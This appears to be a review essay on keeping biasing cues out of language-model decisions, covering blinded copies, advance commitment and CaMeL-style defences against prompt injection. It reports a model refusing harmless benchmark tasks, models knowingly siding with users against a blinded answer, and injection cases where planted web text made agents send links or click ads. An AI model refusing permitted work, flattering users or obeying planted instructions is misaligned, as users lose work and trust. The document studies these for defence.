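The models overcorrected in some scenarios. In the scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 units without an instruction and disfavoured them by 1.95 units when asked what it would have decided if it had not been told the applicant's gender. This looks like an attempt to offset a bias of unknown size.

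Some of the distance may come from the instructions. Asking what the model would have decided without knowing someone's race suggests that fairness is at stake, which could push the answer towards yes in any scenario. Adding the same sentence to the redacted prompts would show how large this effect is. If it is large, the experiment would be weaker evidence about whether models can predict their own behaviour, but the instructions would still have failed to restore the blinded answer.

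Similar instructions have failed against other cues. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), telling models to be neutral usually did not reduce their preference for whatever matched their own identity, and never reduced it strongly. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), the wording of a tool's description affected what models reported about a task. The effect persisted in two of the four models even when they were told to treat the wording as cosmetic.

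### A redacted version in the same conversation

The last row of the table is the most surprising, because the model had a clean text to work from. Christian and Mazor showed the model the full scenario, asked it to rewrite the scenario without race or gender, and inserted a correct rewrite as its reply so that poor editing could not affect the result. They then told the model to imagine that it had never seen the original. Race and gender no longer significantly predicted its answers, but the answers were still far from the blinded ones, with GPT-4.1 shifted towards yes and Qwen towards no.

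An older experiment found the same weakness by measuring accuracy. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) gave Llama-2-70B-chat trivia questions that included a user's opinion, such as "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure." In their method, the model first rewrites the prompt to leave out the opinion, then answers from the rewrite alone.

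| What the model sees when it answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The question and the opinion | 62.8% |
| The same, with an instruction to be unbiased | 71.7% |
| The original and the rewrite | 74.5% |
| The rewrite alone | 80.3% |
| A question that never had an opinion attached | 82.0% |

Adding a clean version helped, but removing the original recovered most of the remaining loss. The instruction also helped here, unlike in the experiment on race and gender. The two studies measure different things, since answers can become more accurate on average without matching those the model would have given without seeing the cue.

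### A tool for asking the copy

Christian and Mazor next gave the models a tool that sends a prompt to a new instance of the same model and returns its reply. The copy sees only that prompt, so the model can redact a scenario, send it to the copy and read how it would have answered without the redacted details.

The models rarely called the tool without an instruction about bias: Qwen did so 0% of the time and GPT-4.1 3%. When they were told to ignore race and gender, Qwen called it 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24%. When they were asked what they would have decided without knowing race and gender, the rates were 8% for Qwen and 35% for GPT-4.1. "Do not discriminate" produced almost no calls, perhaps because the models treated it as a rule about the decision instead of a request to set information aside.

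The redactions were also incomplete. In the calls that followed the two more successful instructions, GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender, but it left gendered pronouns in 33% of calls under one instruction and 18% under the other. Qwen left them in 78% and 65% of calls, respectively, and sometimes stated the gender outright. Some calls described the case but omitted the question, as if the copy had read the earlier conversation.

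To find out what a model does with a good blinded answer, the researchers therefore wrote the redacted prompts themselves. They showed the model a conversation in which it had apparently made a correct call, followed by a yes or a no from the copy, and measured its final answer in both cases. They then combined the two:

P(yes) = P(copy says yes) · P(yes | copy said yes) + P(copy says no) · P(yes | copy said no)

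For example, suppose the copy outputs yes 60% of the time. If the model outputs yes 95% of the time when the copy's output is yes and 10% of the time when it is no, the model's overall rate of yes is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 61%.

Both models overwhelmingly deferred to the copy. Under all three instructions, responses were closer on average to the blinded response than they were with no intervention, and neither model significantly favoured any group.

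This is good evidence that a correct blinded answer helps, but not that the models can blind themselves, because they often failed to call the tool and made poor redactions when they did call it. A developer who already has a clean redaction could also report the copy's answer directly and skip the model that saw the cue. The main reason to keep that model involved is that it can notice when the redaction has removed something the decision needs. This requires at least one extra call and a longer wait.

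### When the copy sides against the user

The second half of the paper is about sycophancy, the tendency of a model to side with its user. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over when to wash the dishes, with an account from each party. Every prompt included both accounts in full, and only their order and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed, which gave 240 prompts.

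Labelling a party as the user raised Qwen's support for that party by 16.1 log-odds units and GPT-4.1's by 9.3. Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them. With instructions, Qwen's bias stayed above 11 units. Two instructions reduced GPT-4.1's bias to between 2.5 and 6.6 units, but telling it not to be sycophantic produced a bias of 5.9 units against the user.

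The models were even worse at using the tool here. Qwen almost never called it. GPT-4.1 called it in roughly 20 to 70% of cases, most often when nobody had mentioned bias. The models' calls often left out information that the copy needed. The researchers again supplied correct calls, which named the parties by random letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q".

Qwen followed the copy 94% of the time when the copy sided with the user and 89% when it did not. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 83% and 76%. The paper also gives Qwen an overall rate of 85%, which is inconsistent with its other two rates because it should lie between them. Sycophancy fell well below its level under instructions alone, but remained statistically significant.

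Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", since they overruled a blinded answer they had been shown. The overrides do show that some of the bias remains when the model has been told what its blinded answer would be. Intent is harder to establish, because the label "my side" may make an unwelcome verdict look less convincing, just as a cue can make a model recheck an inconvenient result and accept a convenient one. The gap in deferral is also only five to seven points, and it was not significant in two of the combinations of model and instruction. The models answered in one word, so they gave no reasons to examine.

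The record of the exchange is useful whichever explanation is right. It contains the redacted prompt, the copy's verdict and the final answer, so a reviewer can go straight to the cases where the verdict and the answer differ. A chain of thought that never mentions the cue gives the reviewer no comparable way to find these cases.

### Splitting a question across separate contexts

Researchers at Anthropic had tried a partial form of blinding three years earlier. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had a model break up a question as follows:

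1. The model reads the full question and lists simpler sub-questions.
2. It answers each sub-question in a new context that contains neither the original question nor the other sub-questions. Later sub-questions can include earlier answers.
3. It reads the original question again, together with all the sub-questions and their answers, and chooses a final answer.

One question was whether The Shins formed before Paramore. Its sub-questions were when each band formed, and the answers were 1996 and 2004. If the user had added that they thought the answer to the original question was no, a model looking up those years would not have seen that opinion.

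The researchers tested this on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, using a model with the same base as Claude 1.3. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 21.3 points with an ordinary chain of thought, by 29.1 points when the model wrote and answered sub-questions within one context, and by 9.2 points when it answered them in separate contexts. Separating the contexts evidently reduced the loss, since using sub-questions without separation increased it.

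The final answer also depended more on the written steps. Corrupting one step changed the answer in 33.6% of cases, compared with 9.6% for an ordinary chain of thought. But accuracy on questions without a cue fell from 86.0% to 81.8%. With worked examples but no written reasoning, the model scored 79.7%, so splitting the question kept only about a third of the accuracy gained from reasoning. Some sub-questions made no sense without their context, and the model sometimes repeated them instead of rewording them.

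The remaining 9.2 points are not surprising, because the model sees the cue in the first and last steps, where it can affect which sub-questions the model asks and how it reads the answers. The method also had no advantage against a second cue, a set of worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A), but this cue hardly affected any of the methods that used reasoning.

Later work has mostly kept the separate contexts and changed what goes into them. Weston and Sukhbaatar's rewriting method followed a few months later. Christian and Mazor also mention Recursive Language Models, a late-2025 system in which a model calls itself on pieces of a long prompt, though its purpose is to handle more text than fits in one context.

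### Evidence from newer models

Qwen2.5 and GPT-4.1 are well behind current models, and neither writes a long chain of thought before it answers. The experiments also forced one-word answers, so they show that a cue shifts a verdict, but not how it would do so through written reasoning. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication on current models, but two studies test closely related ideas on somewhat newer ones.

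*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy. Users made claims on debatable topics, such as that al dente pasta is better than soft pasta. In one condition, a separate model rewrote the claim as a neutral question, and the responding model saw only the question. In another, the responding model rewrote the claim itself and then answered in the same context. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded the responses for traits such as flattery and excessive agreement. On the study's statistical scale, where lower is less sycophantic, the estimate was 1.13 with no intervention, 0.51 with an instruction not to be sycophantic, 0.16 with rewriting in the same context and −0.55 with rewriting by a separate model.

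The order supports keeping the cue out of the context altogether. However, it partly follows from the setup, since a neutral question contains no opinion to flatter. The study also doesn't measure whether the answers match those of a blinded copy.

The main counterevidence comes from Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, who tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Scout, on contested questions such as whether video games make children smarter. They varied only which way the user leaned, and scored each model by:

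S = log₁₀ [ P(yes | user leans yes) / P(yes | user leans no) ]

An instruction not to be sycophantic made some models less sycophantic but made Llama more so. The researchers then gave the models ten worked examples of a short routine: note what the user suggests, consider what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite, reason from general knowledge, answer while ignoring the user, and then decide. With users who sounded fairly sure, Llama's score fell from 0.97 to 0.07. This means it had been about nine times as likely to say yes when the user leaned toward yes, and was only about 1.2 times as likely after seeing the examples. Most of the other models' scores also fell close to zero, although Claude Haiku 4.5 overcorrected and Gemma 3 4B remained somewhat sycophantic.

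So a model may be able to discount a cue that is still in its context, if it has a procedure to follow and room to write. But S compares answers given under two opposite nudges with each other, not with answers given without a nudge. Christian and Mazor's instructions also narrowed the gaps between groups but moved the answers away from the blinded ones, and S would not detect such a shift. Bhalla and Gligorić checked that the models still gave a mixture of yes and no answers, but this rules out only the extreme case in which a model gives the same answer every time. Adding a blinded condition to their experiment would settle the question with little extra work.

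### Finding everything that carries the cue

Christian and Mazor knew what to remove because they had added it. In ordinary use, an influence may go unmentioned because nobody suspects it. Asking the model is not a dependable way to find out. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that models give unreliable accounts of which changes to an input would have altered their decision. A developer could instead delete one detail at a time and see which deletions change the answer. For a résumé with 30 details, this takes 30 extra sets of runs, and it can miss details that matter only in combination.

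Even after a known cue is removed, other details can reveal the same information. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, made 4,000 variants of 100 résumés without names, changing only details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering to suggest one of four ethnicities and two genders in Singapore. Models could infer ethnicity from languages alone and gender from hobbies and activities, and these details could affect hiring outcomes. Asking for explanations sometimes made the bias worse.

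The effect of such proxies is less certain, because the usual test can itself create bias. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports 41,717 comparisons between pairs of résumés. When the model was forced to choose one from each pair, one group appeared to be selected only 0.39 times as often as another, but the format and the order of the résumés caused this gap, not genuine bias. Removing every proxy would also discard useful information, since a second language or a record of volunteering can be a real qualification.

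### When the missing fact was useful

A user's opinion is sometimes right. In Weston and Sukhbaatar's experiment, a model shown the user's opinion and told to be unbiased scored 92% when the user suggested the correct answer and 38% when the user suggested a wrong one. Without any opinion, it scored 82%. Hiding a suggestion lowers accuracy by 10 points when the user is right and raises it by 44 when the user is wrong. If every user made a suggestion, showing the suggestions would raise average accuracy only if more than 44/54, or about 81%, of them were correct.

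The break-even point will differ for other models and tasks, but a developer can estimate it before deciding whether to redact. The calculation doesn't help when the same fact is relevant to one part of a decision and improper in another. A patient's sex may matter for a diagnosis but should not affect how seriously a doctor takes their pain. A copy could assess the pain without knowing the patient's sex while the main model handles the diagnosis, but someone would have to divide the task correctly. Christian and Mazor likewise note that fairness sometimes requires being aware of a fact.

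### Biases that the copy shares

Christian and Mazor's measure uses the model's own blinded answer as the standard, so a blinded copy scores perfectly even when its answer is bad. For example, a copy that reads a résumé without a name may still call an experienced candidate too senior for the job. If the résumé contains no proxies for ethnicity or gender, neither will affect that judgment, but the judgment may be no more sensible than before.

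Some biases have no cue to remove, because the model learned them in training. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026), a model misjudged a line in an image that also misleads people. Naming the illusion did not help, nor did telling the model to ignore prior knowledge and use only the line's geometry. Its average error-prone response was 5.45 dots. A hint in the opposite direction moved the response by 1.25 dots, and only telling the model the correct answer brought the response close to the truth. A fresh copy would have the same weights and see the same image, so it would presumably make the same mistake.

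## Fixing criteria or a plan before the cue arrives

A blinded copy works only if someone can remove the cue from the task, which is often impossible because the cue comes with information the task needs. An employer has to read the application, an analyst has to look at the data, and an agent paying a bill has to open the email that contains it. Advance commitment leaves the cue in place, but the person or model sees it only after settling the criteria, method or plan.

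### Hiring criteria that follow the applicant

In *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005), participants judged applicants for jobs that people associate with one gender, such as police chief. Some applicants were streetwise and others had more formal education. Participants changed their view of what the job required, rather than their view of the applicants' strengths, to favor the applicant whose gender they preferred. When they committed to their criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared.

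A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Two applicants get marks out of ten for street experience and education, and w is the weight on street experience:

score = w · (street experience) + (1 − w) · (education)

Suppose one applicant scores 9 for street smarts and 4 for education, and the other scores 4 and 9. If street smarts have weight w and education has weight 1 − w, the streetwise applicant wins by 7 to 6 when w = 0.6, and the educated one wins by the same margin when w = 0.4. Both weights are easy to defend, so an evaluator who picks w after meeting the applicants can justify hiring either one. Fixing w in advance prevents the evaluator from choosing a weight to suit a preferred applicant.

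Fixing w in advance does not prevent bias in the marks. Suppose w is fixed at 0.6, but the evaluator gives the streetwise applicant 7 for street experience instead of 9 because she is a woman. Her score falls to 5.8 and she loses. Commitment worked so well for Uhlmann and Cohen because their participants committed to the criteria, which was where their bias lay. The résumé experiments by Macar and colleagues suggest that a language model's bias could also enter elsewhere, since the candidate's name affected whether the model called the candidate too senior. A rule stating how many years of experience count as too many would settle that judgment in advance, while a criterion such as "good fit for the role" would leave it open.

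With a language model, a program has to ensure that the criteria come before the résumé. In one call, the model receives only the job description and writes the criteria and scoring rules. The program saves them, and the model applies them to the résumé in a later call. Telling a model to state its criteria first within a single prompt is much weaker, because the model has already read the candidate's name. Huang and colleagues' request to set a standard before answering had the same weakness, since the anchor was already in the prompt.

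### A contract for AI-assisted analysis

Researchers commit themselves in advance by preregistering their studies. Clinical trials require a statistical analysis plan, which specifies the exact estimator and how missing data will be handled before anyone learns which patients got the drug. Social scientists register their hypotheses and procedures before collecting data.

Ashton (2026), in *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, argues that these plans relied on coding being slow. Writing the code for another analysis used to take hours, which limited how many versions a researcher would try. An AI assistant can write it in seconds, and unless somebody keeps a log, there is no record of how many versions came before the reported one.

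In one of Ashton's composite examples, a health insurer wants to know whether requiring prior approval reduced unnecessary scans. A simple comparison before and after the rule shows a 3% reduction, which is not significant. Adjusting for age and sex gives 5% (p = 0.08). The analyst then leaves out emergency scans, which the rule doesn't cover, and gets 7% (p = 0.03). Restricting the sample to continuously enrolled members gives 9% (p = 0.01), and the team reports that figure. The analyst sincerely believes each change is an improvement, but the reported p-value is not adjusted for the three earlier attempts.

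Ashton's proposed remedy, the analysis contract, has three parts, all of which the analyst completes before the AI runs anything:

1. The analyst lists what the method requires of the data. An unmet requirement can stop the analysis, call for a documented sensitivity check, or bring in further requirements.
2. The analyst checks the actual dataset against the list, including where it came from and what anyone did to it on the way.
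3. The analyst names one primary specification, the findings that would make the result untrustworthy, and what the team will disclose whatever the outcome. The team also states whether it has a stake in the result.

The second part has a weakness when the method is difference-in-differences, one of those Ashton covers. This method compares the change in a group that received a programme with the change in a group that did not. It is valid only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the programme, so Ashton's most important check is a plot of the outcome over time for both groups. If the plot includes the months after the programme began, the analyst sees roughly what the result will be before choosing the primary specification. Plotting only the earlier months would still show whether the groups had been moving in parallel, and would keep the result hidden until the third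 part is complete.

Ashton illustrates the proposed contract with composite cases but has not systematically tested it in the field. Ashton expects that people in organisations that reward favourable findings will tend to treat their commitments as revisable once these threaten the result. An analyst who asks an assistant whether the data meet the method's assumptions may also get a confident yes, because the question signals which answer is welcome. Ashton therefore wants a check that analysts can't carry out themselves, such as an audit by a colleague or by a reviewer outside their reporting line.

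A plan also constrains only the choices it specifies. "Control for demographics" leaves open which variables to include, how to group ages and what to do with missing answers, so the analyst will make those choices while looking at the data. The results from Miao and colleagues' agents still differed according to the agents' beliefs when all of them had to estimate the same quantity, because most other choices remained open. An AI analyst's plan should therefore be specific enough for a program to compare it with the code that produced the reported number, since written reports leave out some decisions.

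The insurer's example also shows that a strict plan can lock in a mistake. Leaving out emergency scans was right, because the rule never applied to them. If the team had overlooked this when writing its plan, the plan would have bound it to a worse analysis.

### A program written before the data are read

Researchers can measure this drawback better in software agents, because they can run the same tasks with and without commitment. Here the purpose of commitment is security. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page, and an agent that reads the page may carry it out. The instruction is a hostile cue and far more explicit than a name on a résumé, but it acts at the same point, because the agent chooses its next step with the attacker's text in its context.

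CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), fixes the steps before the agent reads anything from outside. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, and writes a Python program for the whole task.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores whatever the tools return as variables, which the planning model never sees.
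3. When the program needs to make sense of outside text, for example to summarise meeting notes, it passes the text to a second model. This model has no access to the sensitive tools, so it can return a misleading summary but can't send an email.
4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and can block a step that breaks a security rule, such as sending private data to an unauthorised person.

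Peters-Gill and colleagues left out the security rules in step 4 and measured the effect of committing to a program. They used the 97 user tasks of AgentDojo, a standard benchmark covering office work, Slack, banking and travel, but divided the tools among specialised agents under an orchestrator. This barely changed the difficulty, as average success was 71.7%, compared with 71.0% for the original. They also used 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, which covers managing industrial equipment. The figures below are success rates without an attack, when each agent either ran normally or had its own CaMeL program.

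| Model | AgentDojo tasks, normal | AgentDojo tasks, CaMeL | Industrial tasks, normal | Industrial tasks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 88.4% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 81.2% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 75.9% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 64.3% | 20.5% |

Fable 5 often refused harmless AgentDojo tasks, perhaps because it recognised a test about attacks, so its figures cover only the 45 tasks without refusals. Its seven-point loss on those tasks could be due to chance, since most of the table's figures have margins of error between 6 and 10 points. Chance could not explain the larger losses. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed about half of the AgentDojo tasks they would otherwise have completed.

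In return, the attack success rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so on this benchmark CaMeL lowered its task success by 13 points with no measurable security gain. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against concluding much from GPT-5.5's resistance, because the benchmark's attacks may be weaker than ones adapted to the target, and a large public competition produced successful attacks on every frontier model it included.

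### Why fixed programs fail

Most of the failures in these tests occurred because the planning model had to write the program before it saw the data. Sometimes an agent can tell that it needs an extra step only after a tool returns its result. An ordinary agent can then add the step, but a CaMeL agent can take it only if its program already provides for it. In other cases, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or nearby dates. The orchestrator's program continued with the wrong data because it had no check for such substitutions.

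One task asks the system to visit the websites of two people, Dora and Eve, and send them feedback. In a run with a stricter version of CaMeL, the planning model wrote the feedback into the program before any agent had opened the sites. The message praised Dora's "clean design and user-friendly interface". Apart from the attacker's planted text, her page contained only a sentence identifying it as her website and another giving her email address. Peters-Gill and colleagues present this run as completing the task while resisting the attack, but nothing on the page, including the attacker's text, affected the feedback. A better program would have had the second model read the page and draft the message.

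So part of the performance loss comes from bad programs rather than from commitment itself. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan or its permissions along the way. If CaMeL made only those six tasks fail, the loss would be about six points, but GPT-4.1 lost 40. The rest presumably came from tasks that a program written with more foresight could have handled, which would also explain why stronger models tend to lose less.

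Xiang and colleagues conclude from the same count that the benchmark makes fixed plans look better than they are. In their example, an agent has to fetch last week's sales from a billing system. Its plan uses an address that the company has since retired, so the request fails however often the agent repeats it. A plan could include a branch for this error, but not for the errors in a task such as fixing a program's failing tests, where each repair changes which error appears next.

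Committing in advance can also improve results. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, built Baya, an agent that writes and tests its program before it visits a website. Baya succeeded on 77.8% of 581 web tasks. A conventional agent that chose each step after seeing the last result succeeded on 55.1% using only the browser, and on 66.7% when it could also call the site's functions directly. Baya took about 327 seconds per task, compared with 60 for the conventional agent using only the browser and 87 when it could also call functions.

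Much of Baya's success probably came from the preparation. Before the tests, Chow and colleagues went through each site by hand and wrote a complete description of its functions, including rules that the official documentation omitted. For example, one shop's documentation lists product options as optional, but adding shoes to the cart fails unless the program specifies a size. Baya could therefore plan around obstacles that an agent normally discovers through failed attempts. It probably also helped that Baya could repair its program after a failure and that the conventional agents were simple.

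The choice of tasks also helped. Chow and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found no task in this benchmark whose steps depend on what a page contains. Their example of such a task is a request to find an email from the boss and do whatever it asks. No program written in advance can do that safely, because the user has asked the agent to follow instructions in text it is supposed to distrust.

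### Choices left open inside the plan

A program that tells another agent what to do in ordinary language leaves that agent to make its own plan. In another run of the feedback task, where each agent had its own CaMeL program, the orchestrator's program pasted the text of Dora's page into its instruction to the agent that handled Slack. The page contained a planted request to send a link to someone called Alice. The Slack agent treated the whole message as coming from its user and wrote a program that sent the link. The orchestrator had kept to its plan, but one step left the Slack agent to decide what to do, based on an instruction that already contained the cue.

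All the attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL in these tests worked this way. The stricter version, multi-CaMeL, passes outside text to the next agent separately, so that agent's planning model can't read it. This stopped the remaining attacks, but GPT-5.5's success rate on the AgentDojo tasks fell further, from 73.2% to 66.0%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 38.1% to 24.7%.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) applied CaMeL's design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model can't see the screen, so its program has to include branches for everything that might appear there. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 conditional branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for AgentDojo, and roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. Even with these fallbacks, the agents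 kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models working normally.

With π for the program, the earlier formula for how a cue c affects an answer a to a question q becomes:

P(a | q, c) = Σ over π and b of P(π | q) · P(b | π, q, c) · P(a | b, π, q, c)

The cue no longer affects which program the model writes, but if the program contains conditions that depend on outside content, the cue can still affect which branch runs. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated this with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. Dismissing cookie notices is a routine step in such programs, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and ended up on the attacker's website. The planning model had written every step the agent took. Adding branches makes a plan less brittle, but it also gives a cue more opportunities to change what the agent does.

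The last factor in the formula also still contains the cue. An attacker who can't add a step may still alter the values a step uses. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to repay Joe for flowers, and the agent looks up the price on the web. A planted price could make the agent send Joe too much, even though the plan and the recipient are correct. Chow and colleagues explicitly exclude this kind of manipulation from what Baya prevents, so Baya's record of no successful attacks on a security benchmark covers only attempts to make it act outside its program.

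### Replanning when something goes wrong

A fixed plan is less brittle if the agent can change it when it fails. Xiang and colleagues consider such changes necessary for general-purpose agents, but they acknowledge that outside text can then influence the choice again, because the new plan depends on what the agent found.

Baya limits this influence by restricting what the planning model receives. When a program fails, the model gets back its own code and a limited diagnosis of the error, but no content from the website. It can correct how it used a function, but it can't respond to anything on the page.

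*Kaer* (2026) describes a similar rule for teams of agents, in which the planner receives a standard failure message and replans only when a subtask fails. With either of two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol, the system solved the same 8 of 14 tasks. The others typically required information that the agents could learn only while working, such as where the data were. In a task about customer complaints, the first plan missed some of the sources, but every subtask was reported as successful, so the planner never revised the plan. Magentic-One, a system whose planner reads all the agents' replies, completed most of the tasks that required such information.

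In the tests, attacks through replanning worked better than attacks through the data when agents could describe a failure in their own words, but slightly worse when agents had to use standard messages. Allowing replanning is evidently safer when the planner is told only that a step failed, but that limit also prevents it from correcting a plan that runs without errors and misses half of the complaints.

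### Whether a logged exception is good enough

Analysts reasonably reply that plans can't anticipate everything, so people should depart from them when they have a good reason, and record and explain the departure. A reader can then judge whether the reason is sound.

The record certainly helps. If the insurer's team had logged its four analyses, a reader would have known that the 9% was the fourth attempt. But the explanations would have told the reader little, because all of them were good. A cue can determine when someone goes looking for a reason. Suppose a planned test gives a false positive 5% of the time, and an analyst who gets no significant result may try up to three well-justified alternatives. If the four tests were independent, at least one would be significant by chance in:

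1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%

of cases. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but it would still exceed 5% even if every justification in the log were sound.

A log of exceptions also omits the exceptions an agent could have made but didn't. Miao and colleagues quoted two immigration agents, and only one looked for a problem with its first estimate. If both had started from the same registered plan, the log would include that agent's careful departure from it but not the other agent's failure to look.

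People may also fail to keep the log. Ashton cites a study by He and Bu of 5.2 million papers. Only 0.1% of those published after 2023 disclosed any use of AI, although 70% of journals had a disclosure policy. Many of the other papers may not have used AI, so the figure doesn't measure concealment, but it still suggests that disclosure policies achieve little without checks. With AI agents, the surrounding program can keep the log, so it doesn't depend on anyone choosing to do so.

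To make exceptions harder to exploit, the plan can name the conditions for them in advance, and the program can check those conditions in every run, including runs with a welcome result. If nobody foresaw an exception, someone who knows the problem but not the estimate can decide whether to allow it. In the insurer's case, a colleague or a blinded copy of the model could decide whether emergency scans belong in the sample without knowing that leaving them out makes the result significant.

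An analyst who makes an exception to the plan can also report the planned result next to the revised one. The insurer's team would then have published the 3% as well as the 9%. An agent that sends money or deletes files can't do both versions of a task, and logging an exception wouldn't undo a mistake, so the agent needs approval for the exception before it acts.

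## Sending independent runs down competing branches

When an analyst publishes a planned result next to a revised one, readers can see two branches. Independent runs extend this by showing readers the answers from several instances of a model. No single run has to explore the alternatives fairly, as long as the runs together cover the reasonable branches. In practice, runs tend to follow the same few branches, and a vote over their answers hides the disagreement that makes extra runs useful.

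### One hundred and fifty agents on one dataset

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave stock market data to 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Claude Opus 4.6. The data had about seven billion rows and covered every trade and quote update from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Each agent tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed. For each hypothesis, it chose a measure, estimated the average change per year, and delivered a report with its code. The design copies an earlier study in which 164 human teams tested six hypotheses on shared data.

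Every agent worked in its own sealed container. In trial runs without this isolation, agents found other agents' output and copied it, so the software has to enforce independence.

Nobody gave the agents a belief or a hint, so the spread in their results comes from choices the task left open. In the table below, the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the estimates, and the last column gives the share of variation that the most influential choice alone explains.

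| Hypothesis | Median change per year | Interquartile range (points) | Most influential choice | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06% | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Quoted spread | −6.21% | 0.43 | Logarithms or levels | 88% |
| Realized spread | 4.75% | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Trading volume | 5.84% | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
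| Volatility | 3.08% | 0.54 | Logarithms or levels | 21% |
| Price impact | −10.31% | 10.34 | Type of measure | 62% |

Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found it rose by about 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found it fell by about 4.6%. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, so any one report would have looked conclusive. For three of the other hypotheses, the most influential choice explained only 14 to 21% of the variation, so no single decision accounted for most of the disagreement.

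Each model had a stable preference for certain methods. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation and every Opus agent used variance ratios, both standard checks on whether prices follow a random walk. A majority among such agents therefore partly reflects how many of them run on each model. The group had 100 Sonnet and 50 Opus agents, and 58% of it used autocorrelation, but about 29% would have if the numbers had been reversed.

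Gao and Xiao also gave the task to 35 OpenAI Codex agents. All but one measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents, and the interquartile range for volume was 1.7 points, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. The Codex agents agreed more because they tended to choose the same measure, which is not evidence that shares are the better one.

All 150 Claude agents also estimated change by fitting a trend line, and none used the relative-change approach that 58% of the human teams had chosen. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that the instructions may have steered the agents towards a trend by asking for an average change per year. Another 150 runs with the same prompt would probably not have used the relative-change approach either.

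The experiment, including two later rounds of revision, cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. The human study took 27 person-years of work.

### What happened when the agents saw other work

In the second round, two AI reviewers, one Sonnet and one Opus, rated each report and described its main weaknesses. The agents then revised their work. Between the two rounds, 42% of the agents changed measures, but the interquartile range changed by less than 11% on every hypothesis. Across all six hypotheses, 28% of the estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it. One would expect this if several measures are defensible and each has a weakness for a reviewer to criticise.

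In the third round, every agent read the five highest-rated reports and revised again. Within the families of measures on which agents converged, the interquartile range fell by 80 to 99%. Of the agents that had used autocorrelation, 71% switched to variance ratios, which the top reports used.

The results on trading volume suggest that the agents were mostly imitating, as Gao and Xiao conclude, rather than learning from better work. In those results, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. In a group with 90 dollar agents and 60 share agents, roughly the first-round split, these rates would leave about 53 dollar agents and 97 share agents. It is hard to think of an analytical reason for switching in both directions. However, all the agents went through every round, so there is no comparison group that revised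 without seeing the top reports. Some of the switching may be the ordinary churn that also appeared in the second round.

The top reports influenced the agents much as a professor's opinion attached to an exam question would. Anyone who wants independent answers should therefore collect each agent's answer before it sees the others' answers.

### Separate runs with the same slanted instruction

Isolation keeps runs from influencing one another, but a cue that all of them receive can still affect them all. Bertran and colleagues showed that a shared instruction can have a large effect. They collected 4,946 runs from four models on three datasets: the one on football referees, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and a US election survey. Each run had one of five personas: one was neutral, two described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, and two instructed the agent to look for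 supporting results. One of the last two openly encouraged the agent to search through analyses until one supported the hypothesis.

Runs supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often with the most aggressive persona than with the one that called the hypothesis implausible. Most of that gap came from the instruction to look for support, not from the stated belief.

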